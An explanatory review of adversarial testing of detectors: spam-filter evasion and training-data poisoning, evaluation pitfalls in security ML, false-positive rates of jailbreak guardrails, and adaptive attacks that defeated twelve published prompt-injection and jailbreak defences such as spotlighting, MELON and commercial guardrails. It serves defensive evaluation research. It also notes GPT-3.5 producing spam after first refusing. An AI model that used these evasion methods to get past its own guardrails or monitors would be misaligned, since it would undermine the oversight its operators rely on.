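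Lowd and Meek's attacker can see only whether the filter accepts or blocks a message. He starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last accepted version and the first blocked version differ by a single word, so they lie just on either side of the filter's threshold. He then adds each word in a dictionary separately to the version that was just blocked. A word is "good" if adding it makes the filter accept the message.

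The attacker can stop when he has enough good words, or use more queries to find the best ones. He compares them by adding each to the barely blocked message together with a word that looks like spam. If the filter accepts the message, the good word outweighs the bad one. By repeating this with different bad words, he can gradually identify the strongest good words.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
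|---|---|---|
| Best list from guesswork | 112 words, no queries | 149 words, no queries |
| First good words found | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Best good words found | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate. But the maximum entropy filter was much easier to defeat once the attacker could send queries. It gave some words very large weights, and the word most indicative of legitimate mail supplied 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to pass. An operator who chose between the two filters using a held-out test would have picked the more vulnerable one.

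These word counts are calculated from average weights and assume that the filters wrongly block 10% of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek attributed some of that 10% to users' labelling mistakes. They found the filters more vulnerable when the rate was 5%, as the worked example would suggest. A commercial service that wants far fewer false positives might be more vulnerable still.

In another experiment, Lowd and Meek added up to 100 good words to real spam. This reduced the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% or 87%, depending on the list, and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by over 99%. They then retrained the filters on messages altered in the same way, and both returned to within about 1.4% of their original performance. Lowd and Meek called frequent retraining the only remedy they knew, but acknowledged that it depends on operators retraining faster than spammers can find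 new words. They didn't report searching for new good words after retraining, so the experiment shows only that retraining works against a list already used in the training messages.

### Poisoning the training mail

Attackers can also exploit a filter's retraining. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 report in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter began to treat those words as signs of spam. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

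In 2006 Graham-Cumming tried to get spam past a filter by poisoning its training data. He sent it many junk messages, each containing one random eight-letter word, and the filter retrained itself on every message it received. If "refinance" occurs in 10% of the training spam and the junk doubles the amount of that spam, the word then occurs in only 5% of it, and the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail falls from 20 to 10. Graham-Cumming needed 341,700 junk messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered, and an operator could prevent even this by deleting rare words from the filter's database.

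Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable", though he thought researchers should keep looking for new attacks. Five months later, he and Guillion described a new attack that could "blind" POPFile with a single word (*Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, 2006).

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues published an attack that needed far fewer messages. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains SpamBayes on all the mail its staff receive and correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but can't choose the header. He wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that people stop using it.

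In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that each contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The simple ratio from the earlier examples shows why a few such messages can do much damage. Suppose the training data contains 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "invoice" occurs in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its ratio is 0.1% divided by 1%, or 1/10, so it counts strongly in a message's favour. After 101 attack messages are added to the spam, "invoice" occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, or about 2.1%. Its ratio rises to about 2.1, which makes it evidence of spam. The same happens to thousands of other words at once. SpamBayes uses a more elaborate formula, but it also starts from such counts.

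Nelson and colleagues ran the attack on the TREC 2005 collection, which combines mail from the energy company Enron with added spam. With a list of 90,000 words from Usenet discussions, 101 attack messages among 10,000 made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Although the attack messages were only 1% of the total, they must have contained about three times as many words as all the other mail put together, because at 2% the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many. A limit on message length might stop this version. Nelson and colleagues thought that an attacker could get around such checks, but they didn't test this.

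In a focused attack, the attacker tries to make the filter block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. He sends spam containing words he expects the email to use, perhaps the names of the competitor's products and employees. Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and trained the filter on 5,000 other messages plus 300 from the attacker. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 12 of the 20 targets. The filter rated the guessed words as much more likely to indicate spam, and the target's other words as only slightly less likely to.

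For this attack, the attacker's messages must make up far more than 1% of the training data. Nelson and colleagues say the 300 messages equal 16% of the original number of training emails, although 300 is 6% of the 5,000 they describe. When the attacker used 100 messages and guessed half of the target email's words correctly, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

The researchers also tested two defences. One, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), checks every new message before the filter learns from it. It trains a small filter with and without the message and compares how well the two versions classify 50 other messages. On average, each dictionary-attack message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, while no ordinary spam message added more than 4.4. A threshold between these figures caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

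RONI couldn't detect the focused attack, because that attack targets an email that hasn't arrived yet and the 50 test messages may show no sign of the damage. An attacker who knew about RONI might also split a dictionary into many short messages, each doing too little harm to be rejected. Nelson and colleagues didn't report testing an attack designed to get past it.

The other defence recalculates the thresholds for "spam" and "unsure" from half of the training mail. It relies on the order of the scores, which stays much the same because a dictionary attack tends to raise the scores of spam and legitimate mail together. With this defence, SpamBayes never labelled legitimate mail as spam, though it was unsure about a moderate amount. But it also became unsure about almost all spam, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages. Users would have had to sort out most of the spam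 themselves.

### Deep-learning filters and AI-written mail

These early experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since many modern filters use deep learning. In 2025, Hotoğlu and colleagues tested six deep-learning filters on the SpamAssassin, Enron and TREC 2007 collections. Three were the LSTM, the transformer and distilBERT. The others were a dense network (the plainest kind of neural network), a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short patterns of neighbouring words, and an LSTM with an attention layer, which gives more weight to the most relevant words.

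To decide which words to change, the researchers gave the LSTM filter one word at a time and recorded its estimate of how likely the word was to come from spam. They then changed the words with the highest scores in spam and the lowest in legitimate mail. For the Enron collection, they selected 3% of the words. In one attack they replaced each selected word with a marker for words outside the filter's vocabulary, and in another they inserted random letters amounting to 30% of the word's length. They also added whole sentences, and used GPT-3.5 to write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. The table shows the percentage accuracy of filters trained on the Enron collection.

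| Filter | No attack | Unknown words | Inserted letters | Innocent sentence added to spam | Spam sentence added to legitimate mail | AI-written emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 55.4 | 64.4 | 98.4 | 86.4 | 45.6 |
| Dense | 98.4 | 81.1 | 79.4 | 91.2 | 69.2 | 32.2 |
| CNN | 98.9 | 88.8 | 77.1 | 59.3 | 91.4 | 39.5 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 76.3 | 79.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 39.8 |
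| Transformer | 97.2 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 96.3 | 56.0 | 39.6 |
| distilBERT | 97.3 | 55.4 | 63.7 | 92.2 | 76.2 | 71.0 |

About half of the Enron test messages are legitimate, so a filter that let everything through would be 49% accurate. The accuracy of the LSTM and distilBERT fell almost to that level when the attack replaced words with the unknown-word marker. Results for the other two collections were broadly similar, although the attacks did less damage on TREC 2007, where Hotoğlu and colleagues changed only 0.3% of the words.

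The attacker has one advantage over an ordinary sender: he sees the LSTM's numerical scores, while an ordinary sender can at best find out whether a message arrived. But he never queries the other five filters, so the attack on them is static. An attack designed for each filter might well do more damage.

The results also depend heavily on how the words are chosen. When Hotoğlu and colleagues chose them by the weights in the attention layer instead, every filter kept an accuracy of at least 84% under the unknown-word attack. The LSTM's accuracy was 87%, compared with 55% under the other selection method. A tester who had tried only the attention-based method would have thought the filters much safer.

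The word changes that most reduced the filters' accuracy also made the text hardest to read. Inserting random letters turned "localhost" into "loscahblhost", and readers may give up on an advertisement full of such words. Replacing words with synonyms, which keeps the message readable, reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, perhaps partly because many of the selected words had no synonym and stayed the same. Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledged that it was hard to verify whether an altered email was still spam. Some of the emails that evaded the filters may therefore be useless to spammers.

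A spammer can easily add an innocent sentence to his own message, but this reduced the transformer's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The drop to 56% came from adding spam sentences to legitimate mail, which a spammer usually can't do. The published results also seem to contain errors. The paper describes all six filters as highly resilient to innocent sentences, but its table lists the CNN's accuracy as 59.3%, and the LSTM with attention has identical counts for both sentence attacks.

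Five of the six filters classified fewer than half of the AI-written emails correctly. This doesn't show that language models are very good at evading filters, because nobody asked the model, GPT-3.5, to get past one or told it which messages had succeeded. It refused a direct request for spam and then produced some "for educational purposes". The published samples offer 50% off everything with a free phone, or a free holiday in the Maldives, and most people would recognise them as spam at once.

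A more likely explanation is that the filters were trained on very old mail. Enron collapsed in 2001, and its employees' emails are a poor guide to how a modern office worker, or a language model imitating one, writes about a team-building event. Hotoğlu and colleagues describe the three collections as relatively outdated. They didn't test the filters on recent emails written by people, so they can't separate the effect of AI authorship from that of the training data's age. DistilBERT may have done better than the others because it had already been trained on general text. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by 2025, and a spammer with a newer one could generate many versions of a message and keep those that get through.

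### From public filters to mail providers

None of these researchers attacked a large mail provider's working filter. Lowd and Meek came closest by using recent mail from Hotmail users, but they trained the filters themselves. A provider can also consider the sender's reputation, the links in a message and reports from users who have already received it. Adding innocent words changes none of these. According to Hotoğlu and colleagues, Google applies hundreds of rules to decide whether an email is valid.

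An operator therefore can't use the laboratory figures to work out how much spam would reach people's inboxes. The other checks don't make the text filter's weaknesses harmless, since spammers can try to evade those checks too. Wittel and Wu mentioned that spammers could send mail through other people's infected computers and vary the web addresses in their messages. A realistic test would combine these methods with changes to the text.

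The experiments also can't show whether operators run similar tests on their own filters. Lowd and Meek complained in 2005 that most evaluations of spam filters left out the adversary, but they were writing about published research, and providers have good reason not to publish their filters' weaknesses. Outside researchers mostly have to use public collections of email. Hotoğlu and colleagues chose theirs because earlier studies had used them, which makes results easier to compare but means that researchers keep testing new attacks on the same old email.

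## Audits of published accuracy figures

The previous section showed how far attackers could lower the high accuracy of spam filters. The starting accuracy figures may themselves be too high. If researchers design a held-out test badly, a detector can do much worse on real traffic than in the test, even when nobody is trying to defeat it.

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues looked for such mistakes in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. They skimmed ten years of papers and chose ones that made prominent use of machine learning and covered a variety of topics, including six on malware and four on network intrusion. They acknowledge some bias in this selection, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

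Two reviewers independently checked each paper for ten pitfalls, and a third helped settle disagreements. When the reviewers were unsure, they gave the paper the benefit of the doubt. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls, wholly or in part. For each pitfall, the table counts only papers in which it was fully present and not discussed.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
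| Sampling bias | The data don't represent what the detector will face | 18 |
| Label inaccuracy | Some examples have wrong or unstable labels | 3 |
| Data snooping | The model learns from information it wouldn't have in practice | 17 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on accidental features of the data | 6 |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune the settings on the test data | 3 |
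| Inappropriate baseline | Researchers don't compare the model with suitable alternatives | 6 |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen figures hide errors that matter in use | 10 |
| Base rate fallacy | Researchers forget how rare attacks are | 3 |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tries the system in realistic conditions or discusses its practical limits | 14 |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers neglect attacks on the model itself | 5 |

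Counting partial cases, sampling bias affected 90% of the papers and data snooping affected 73%. More than half had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate. In all but five of these papers, the researchers had partly addressed the problem or acknowledged it in the text. Arp and colleagues consider it mandatory in security research to evaluate attacks on the model, and they think the evaluation should in most cases assume an attacker who adapts to the system.

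They also wrote to 135 authors of the 30 papers. All 49 who replied agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall, and they admitted to an average of 2.77 pitfalls each. But the respondents had worked on only 13 of the papers, and people who accept a criticism may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

### What better tests changed

Data snooping, also known as data leakage, can happen when a researcher building a spam filter that gives more weight to rare words counts how rare each word is across her whole collection before setting aside some of the mail for testing. The weights then contain information about the test messages, which an operator could never have about future mail. Arp and colleagues call this a common mistake.

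Researchers measured the effect of sampling bias by training Android malware detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. They then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google Play. The share of malware caught by a detector using the features of Drebin, a well-known system, fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, so it missed about four times as much. With the original data, the detector had partly learned to tell which store an app came from. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com.

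Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% in the same experiment, too little to reveal the problem. Harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones by ten to one, so a program that called every app harmless would have been 91% accurate.

An unsuitable baseline can make a complicated detector look necessary when it isn't. The intrusion detector Kitsune takes 115 measurements of each network packet and feeds them to a set of neural networks. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm if the number is unusually high or low. On a recording of Mirai, malware that spreads between internet-connected devices, Kitsune detected 88.2% of the malicious packets at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the rule detected 99.6%.

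The rule did well on this recording because the attack obviously changed the amount of traffic, and all the harmless activity seemed to stop when it began. Arp and colleagues don't claim that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network, where an attack would probably make up a tiny part of the traffic. But a test that such a crude rule can pass doesn't show that the neural networks are needed.

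The results were similar for VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in program code. At a false positive rate of 2.9%, it found 81.8% of the flawed samples, while a linear model one-eighteenth of its size found 96.3%.

These case studies show that the pitfalls can do serious damage, but not how much they typically do, because Arp and colleagues chose four examples from fields they worked in. Retraining also repaired some of the damage. Two systems that identify a program's author from its code lost 48% of their accuracy when the researchers removed unused code from the test files. This happened because the data came from a competition where programmers tended to paste the same template into every entry. After retraining on files without the unused code, one system lost only 6% and the other 7%.

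### Testing in order of time

Leakage can also happen through dates. Researchers often use tenfold cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts at random and testing the model on each part after training it on the other nine. If the data cover several years, the model trains on examples newer than some of those in the test. This is a particular problem with malware, which comes in families of similar programs. After a random split, the training data will probably include at least one member of every family in the test, whereas a detector in use keeps encountering new families.

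Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They tested Drebin and MaMaDroid, which looks at the pattern of calls between an app's functions. They reported F₁ scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of malware that the detector catches):

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

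| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Dates mixed at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles actual use, because an operator can't train a detector on future malware. Testing on apps older than the training data gives a higher score, since a detector trained on later members of a malware family will often recognise the older ones.

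The proportion of malware in the test matters just as much. MaMaDroid's developers reported F₁ scores of up to 0.99 in a test where 86% of the apps were malicious. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 with the dates mixed and 0.96 in time order, so time appeared to make little difference. But a program that calls every app malicious would score 0.95 on such data, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1. With the same training data and a more realistic 10% of malware in the test, MaMaDroid scored 0.30 in time order.

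A biased test can also lead an operator to choose the wrong detector. The scores in the original papers would have favoured MaMaDroid, but it came last when the detectors were tested in time order. A third detector, which used deep learning, did best, with an average F₁ of 0.64 over the two years, although Drebin was ahead for the first few months.

Pendlebury and colleagues left the models unchanged for two years, so an operator who retrained a detector regularly would see smaller falls than these. Even with retraining, however, classifiers may not perform consistently over time, according to an extended version of the paper, *TESSERACT* (2024).

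The time-ordered scores may also be too high. Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that only one, two or three antivirus scanners had flagged, about 13% of the source collection, because their labels were uncertain. A detector in use has to classify those apps too. Arp and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *TESSERACT*, advise against removing uncertain cases from test data.

### When almost everything is harmless

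Even an honest false positive rate is easy to misread. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of 100,000 messages, 100 are malicious and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless messages, which is 999. The share of alarms that are real is:

99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

Someone who checks every alarm will look at about ten harmless messages for each malicious one. Catching all 100 malicious messages would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9.1%, while lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. In a test collection that was half malicious, 99% of the original detector's alarms would be real, so a researcher using that collection might never notice the problem.

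Sommer and Paxson (2010) observed that organisations rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions on real networks, despite extensive academic research. They argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks machine learning does well. This is partly because attacks are rare, so even a detector with a low error rate can raise more false alarms than real ones. A wrong book recommendation does little harm, but a security team that gets ten false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them all.

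The arithmetic still holds, though deployment may have changed a good deal since 2010. Arp and colleagues cite Sommer and Paxson's related point that real network traffic varies so much that a threshold chosen in the laboratory may not give the same error rates in use. Guardrails for language models have this problem too.

### A false-positive budget for guardrails

Many guardrails score each prompt and block it if the score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator first chooses a false-positive budget, which is the share of harmless prompts they are willing to block. If the budget is 5%, they take a sample of harmless prompts and choose the threshold that blocks 5% of them. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) asked whether guardrails stay within this budget when the prompts come from real users.

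The researchers tested five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce something it would otherwise refuse. Four of the detectors looked for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal activity, and the fifth looked only at how unpredictable the text was. They used four open language models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. They set the thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then counted false positives on 500 prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of messages from real users.

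MTK, the detector the researchers studied most closely, wrongly blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model, which was 2.3 to 5.4 times the 5% budget. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded 5%. A sample of 200 prompts gives only a rough threshold, but the researchers calculated that chance would rarely push the rate above about 9%, and most of the results were higher than that. When they set MTK's threshold on an equally small sample from ToxicChat, it produced fewer false positives than the Dolly threshold, so the main problem was the kind of prompt, not the sample size.

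An operator can bring the share of wrongly blocked prompts back close to the limit by setting the threshold on real users' prompts, but the detector then catches fewer attacks. With the language model Llama-2 and a threshold set on Dolly, one of the five detectors, a simple linear model, caught an average of 95.4% of jailbreaks across the twelve families and wrongly blocked 19.8% of ToxicChat prompts. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, it caught 70.5% and wrongly blocked 4.0%.

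If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, then out of 100,000 prompts the Dolly threshold would block about 95 jailbreaks and 19,800 harmless prompts. The ToxicChat threshold would block about 70 jailbreaks and 4,000 harmless prompts. Even at the ToxicChat threshold, fewer than 2% of the blocked prompts would be jailbreaks, and a service that blocked 4,000 harmless prompts a day might well switch the guardrail off.

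Under a stricter limit of 1% of harmless prompts blocked, none of the four detectors that use internal activity caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average. Developers often summarise such detectors by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. With the language model Llama-3, MTK had a high average AUROC of 0.962 but caught only 17.4% of jailbreaks at the 1% limit. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would block too many harmless prompts to be usable.

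Averages over attack families can also mislead. With Llama-3 and a 5% budget, MTK caught 74.2% of jailbreaks on average but only 0.2% of those in the SAA family, which adds a suffix and other fixed text to a harmful request. Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 more prompts of this kind, each with a different request. MTK caught 96.9% of them without the suffix but only 0.7% with it, even though nobody had tuned the suffixes against MTK.

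Updating a detector with examples of a new attack can make it worse at catching others. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. When the researchers replaced 200 of the malicious ones with prompts resembling SAA, MTK caught every SAA attack on Llama-3, but its average detection rate for the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On another model, Mistral, the same change reduced detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who updates a guardrail after a new attack therefore needs to test it again on the old ones.

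MTK's results also depended on the random seed, a number that determines, among other things, which reference prompts MTK uses. Tehabsim and colleagues tried about 50 seeds for each language model. The seed in the published software ranked first by average AUROC for three models and second for the fourth. That would be extremely unlikely if the developers had picked seeds at random, but Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose them.

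The language models in this study were small and old by 2026, and MTK and the others are research detectors, so the exact rates may not apply to commercial guardrails. ToxicChat and WildChat also only approximate any particular company's traffic. But a supplier's false positive rate has the same weakness if it was measured on prompts unlike the customer's. The customer can easily check the rate by running the guardrail on a sample of its own traffic before letting it block anything.

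### Signs of better practice

The study of jailbreak detectors follows much of the advice from the earlier audits. It uses real users' prompts, fixes the false positive rate and reports each attack family separately. *WAPP* (2026) is another recent example. It describes a firewall that learns what legitimate requests to a website look like and blocks the rest. The paper cites Arp and colleagues, *TESSERACT*, and Sommer and Paxson. It tests the firewall on requests kept out of training and reports false positives separately from blocked attacks.

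They also used a suitable baseline, a fixed statistical procedure for writing the firewall's rules. It blocked attacks about as well as a language model did, without the cost of running one. The tests only partly avoid the pitfall of lab-only evaluation, because they used three controlled applications rather than production traffic.

Other work suggests that the old problems persist. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, cites three comparisons of intrusion-detection algorithms, each with a different algorithm performing best. In the first, random forests (collections of decision trees) came top with 99.9% accuracy, against 98% for two kinds of neural network. Deep feed-forward networks did best in the second, and recurrent networks, which process data in sequence, did best in the third. Le thinks the simplest explanation is that the researchers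 ran their tests differently, which can change the results by more than the gap between the algorithms.

Le chose the 151 works in the review by judgement and was the only person to classify them, so the review can't show how common the problem is. To find out whether practice has improved overall, someone would have to repeat Arp and colleagues' count on recent papers, preferably a random sample of them.

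## Re-testing defences with attackers who adapt

Better data and fairer thresholds make a held-out figure more realistic, but an operator still can't use it to predict what will happen when someone attacks the detector. Many developers of new defences test them against attacks before publishing, and often report that few or none succeeded. Other researchers have repeatedly attacked the same defences with more effort and got very different results.

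In most of these attacks, the attacker repeatedly changes an input, scores each change by how close it comes to getting past the defence, and uses the best candidates to propose further changes. Lowd and Meek's search for good words was a simple version in which the only score was whether the filter accepted the message. A more informative score makes the search faster, and an attacker who can see inside a neural network has the most informative score.

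### Following the gradient

Researchers developed the standard white-box attack mainly on programs that recognise images. The attacker may change each number in the image by at most a small amount ε, so that a person would hardly notice. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then repeats one step many times:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and y is its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇L gives the effect of each number in the image on the loss, and its sign tells the attacker whether to raise or lower that number. The attacker moves every number by the step size α. The projection Π then takes any number that has moved more than ε from its original value and puts it back at the limit. (The attacker is climbing here, although the method takes its name from the version that descends.)

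Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, which testers usually scale to between 0 and 1, with ε set at 8/255, or about 0.03. Suppose the classifier simply adds up these numbers with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If the attacker moves each number by the full amount in the right direction, the score changes by:

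3,072 × 8/255 × 0.1 ≈ 9.6

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.2. A tester who only adds random noise could therefore think that small changes barely affect the classifier. One step is enough for a linear classifier like this one, but in a deep network the gradient changes with the image, so the attacker takes many smaller steps.

### Defences that hid the gradient

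A defence can stop PGD without making the model any harder to fool. Suppose a program rounds every number in an image to the nearest tenth before classifying it. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't tell how to change the image. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient and put it back when checking whether the altered image fools the model.

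In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers claimed that the defences could withstand white-box attacks but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on missing or misleading gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

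In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines that includes several checks on the attack itself. For example, an attack with no limit on how much it can change a picture should always succeed, because it could replace the whole picture. If it fails, the attack is faulty. A white-box attack should also do at least as well as a black-box one, since the attacker knows more about the model.

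In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they examined. The developers of these defences had tried to test them against adaptive attacks, but not thoroughly enough. The researchers chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for all published defences.

Designing a new attack for each defence takes expert time. Croce and Hein (2020) offered a partly automatic alternative, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on each model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's classification, and one searches at random without using gradients. An image counts towards the model's accuracy under attack only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack,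 and in all but one case accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported.

The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack to compare models under the same conditions. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues set a record of about 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255, while the best ordinary models classified nearly all unaltered images correctly. A decade after researchers began working on the problem, attackers could still defeat the most robust model on about a quarter of the images. The leaderboard restricts which defences it accepts because some designs, such as those that add randomness, can make AutoAttack's results unreliable and need to be tested with an attack designed for them.

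### Twelve defences for language models

Gradient attacks work less well on text, because words cannot be changed by small amounts. One well-known method needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to choose a string of only 20 tokens. Perhaps partly for this reason, developers of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection went back to easier tests. Many used a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence.

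Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve such defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it used four families of attack:

- Gradient attacks, which the researchers tried on only one defence because they considered them unreliable for text.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes attacks and its developers adjust it to favour whatever scores well. In each session the model made five attempts, seeing the defended system's output and a score after each. It had 32 sessions for each example.
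- Search, in which one language model rewrites earlier attacks and another rates from 1 to 10 how close each came to succeeding. The researchers allowed up to 800 queries for each scenario.
- An online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. After each attempt, participants could see what the AI agent had done and try again.

For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack they thought most likely to defeat it. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers sometimes raised their score without achieving anything. Against one defence, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo it.

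Three of the defences work by changing the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the text that the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both were tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which the attacker can plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Static attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against these two defences, but the search attack's success rate was above 95%. The third defence, RPO, is meant to stop jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack defeated it in 98% of cases and the gradient attack in 96%.

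Developers had trained three other models on examples of attacks. They had reported that static attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 2% of the time against one of these, MetaSecAlign, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case against the other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

Four of the defences were guardrails. When they protected Gemini-2.5 Pro, the search attack succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's commercial product Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful messages looked like ordinary office notes, so a guardrail could hardly have blocked them without also blocking a lot of legitimate text.

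The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and treats the input as an attack if the model fails. Attackers got past it by writing text that didn't interfere with the key but changed what the main task meant. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes any of the same actions. On the model Llama-3.3, the search attack defeated MELON in 76% of scenarios without a description of how MELON worked, and in 95% when the researchers included one.

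The table shows the AgentDojo results in percent. An attack succeeds in a scenario if at least one of up to 800 attempts makes the agent carry out the attacker's task. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini-2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
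| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no defence, but the search attack defeated the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. A tester who used only the static attack would have concluded that the model didn't need a defence.

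Attack success against spotlighting rose from 1% with static attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones, but the 1% was mostly due to the model used in the test, MetaSecAlign. Its developers had already trained it to resist such attacks, and static attacks succeeded against it only 5% of the time with no added defence. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, spotlighting lowered the success rate of static attacks only from 30% to 28%.

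PIGuard resisted the search better than any other defence on Gemini-2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. An operator would probably have to loosen PIGuard before using it, and Nasr and colleagues doubted that it would stay resistant once loosened.

### How much the twelve failures prove

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources an attacker would need. They deliberately gave the attacker a large budget, as is usual in security research, and argued that a defence that fails after a day's work by a cluster of commercial processors isn't really secure. That is a fair standard for judging a developer's claim that a defence is robust. An operator may still want a breakable defence if attackers need enough resources to break it.

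By that measure, some of the defences helped a little and others hardly at all. The search attack needed a median of 13 queries to defeat undefended Gemini-2.5 Pro, 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians cover only the scenarios in which the attack succeeded, so they leave out the 29% in which PIGuard stopped it. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack, with medians of 58 queries undefended and 110 with MELON.

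The competition gives another rough measure. In one scenario with Gemini-2.5 Pro reasoning at length, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so an attacker would have needed about 28 times as many attempts. But in another scenario, with the smaller Gemini-2.5 Flash, the success rate was 9.3% without the PromptGuard guardrail and 23.8% with it. The guardrail probably didn't help the attackers. The participants varied in skill, and the organisers paid for the shortest successful attack, which encouraged people who had found a successful attack to keep submitting variations. The success rate per submission therefore reflects the participants as much as the defence.

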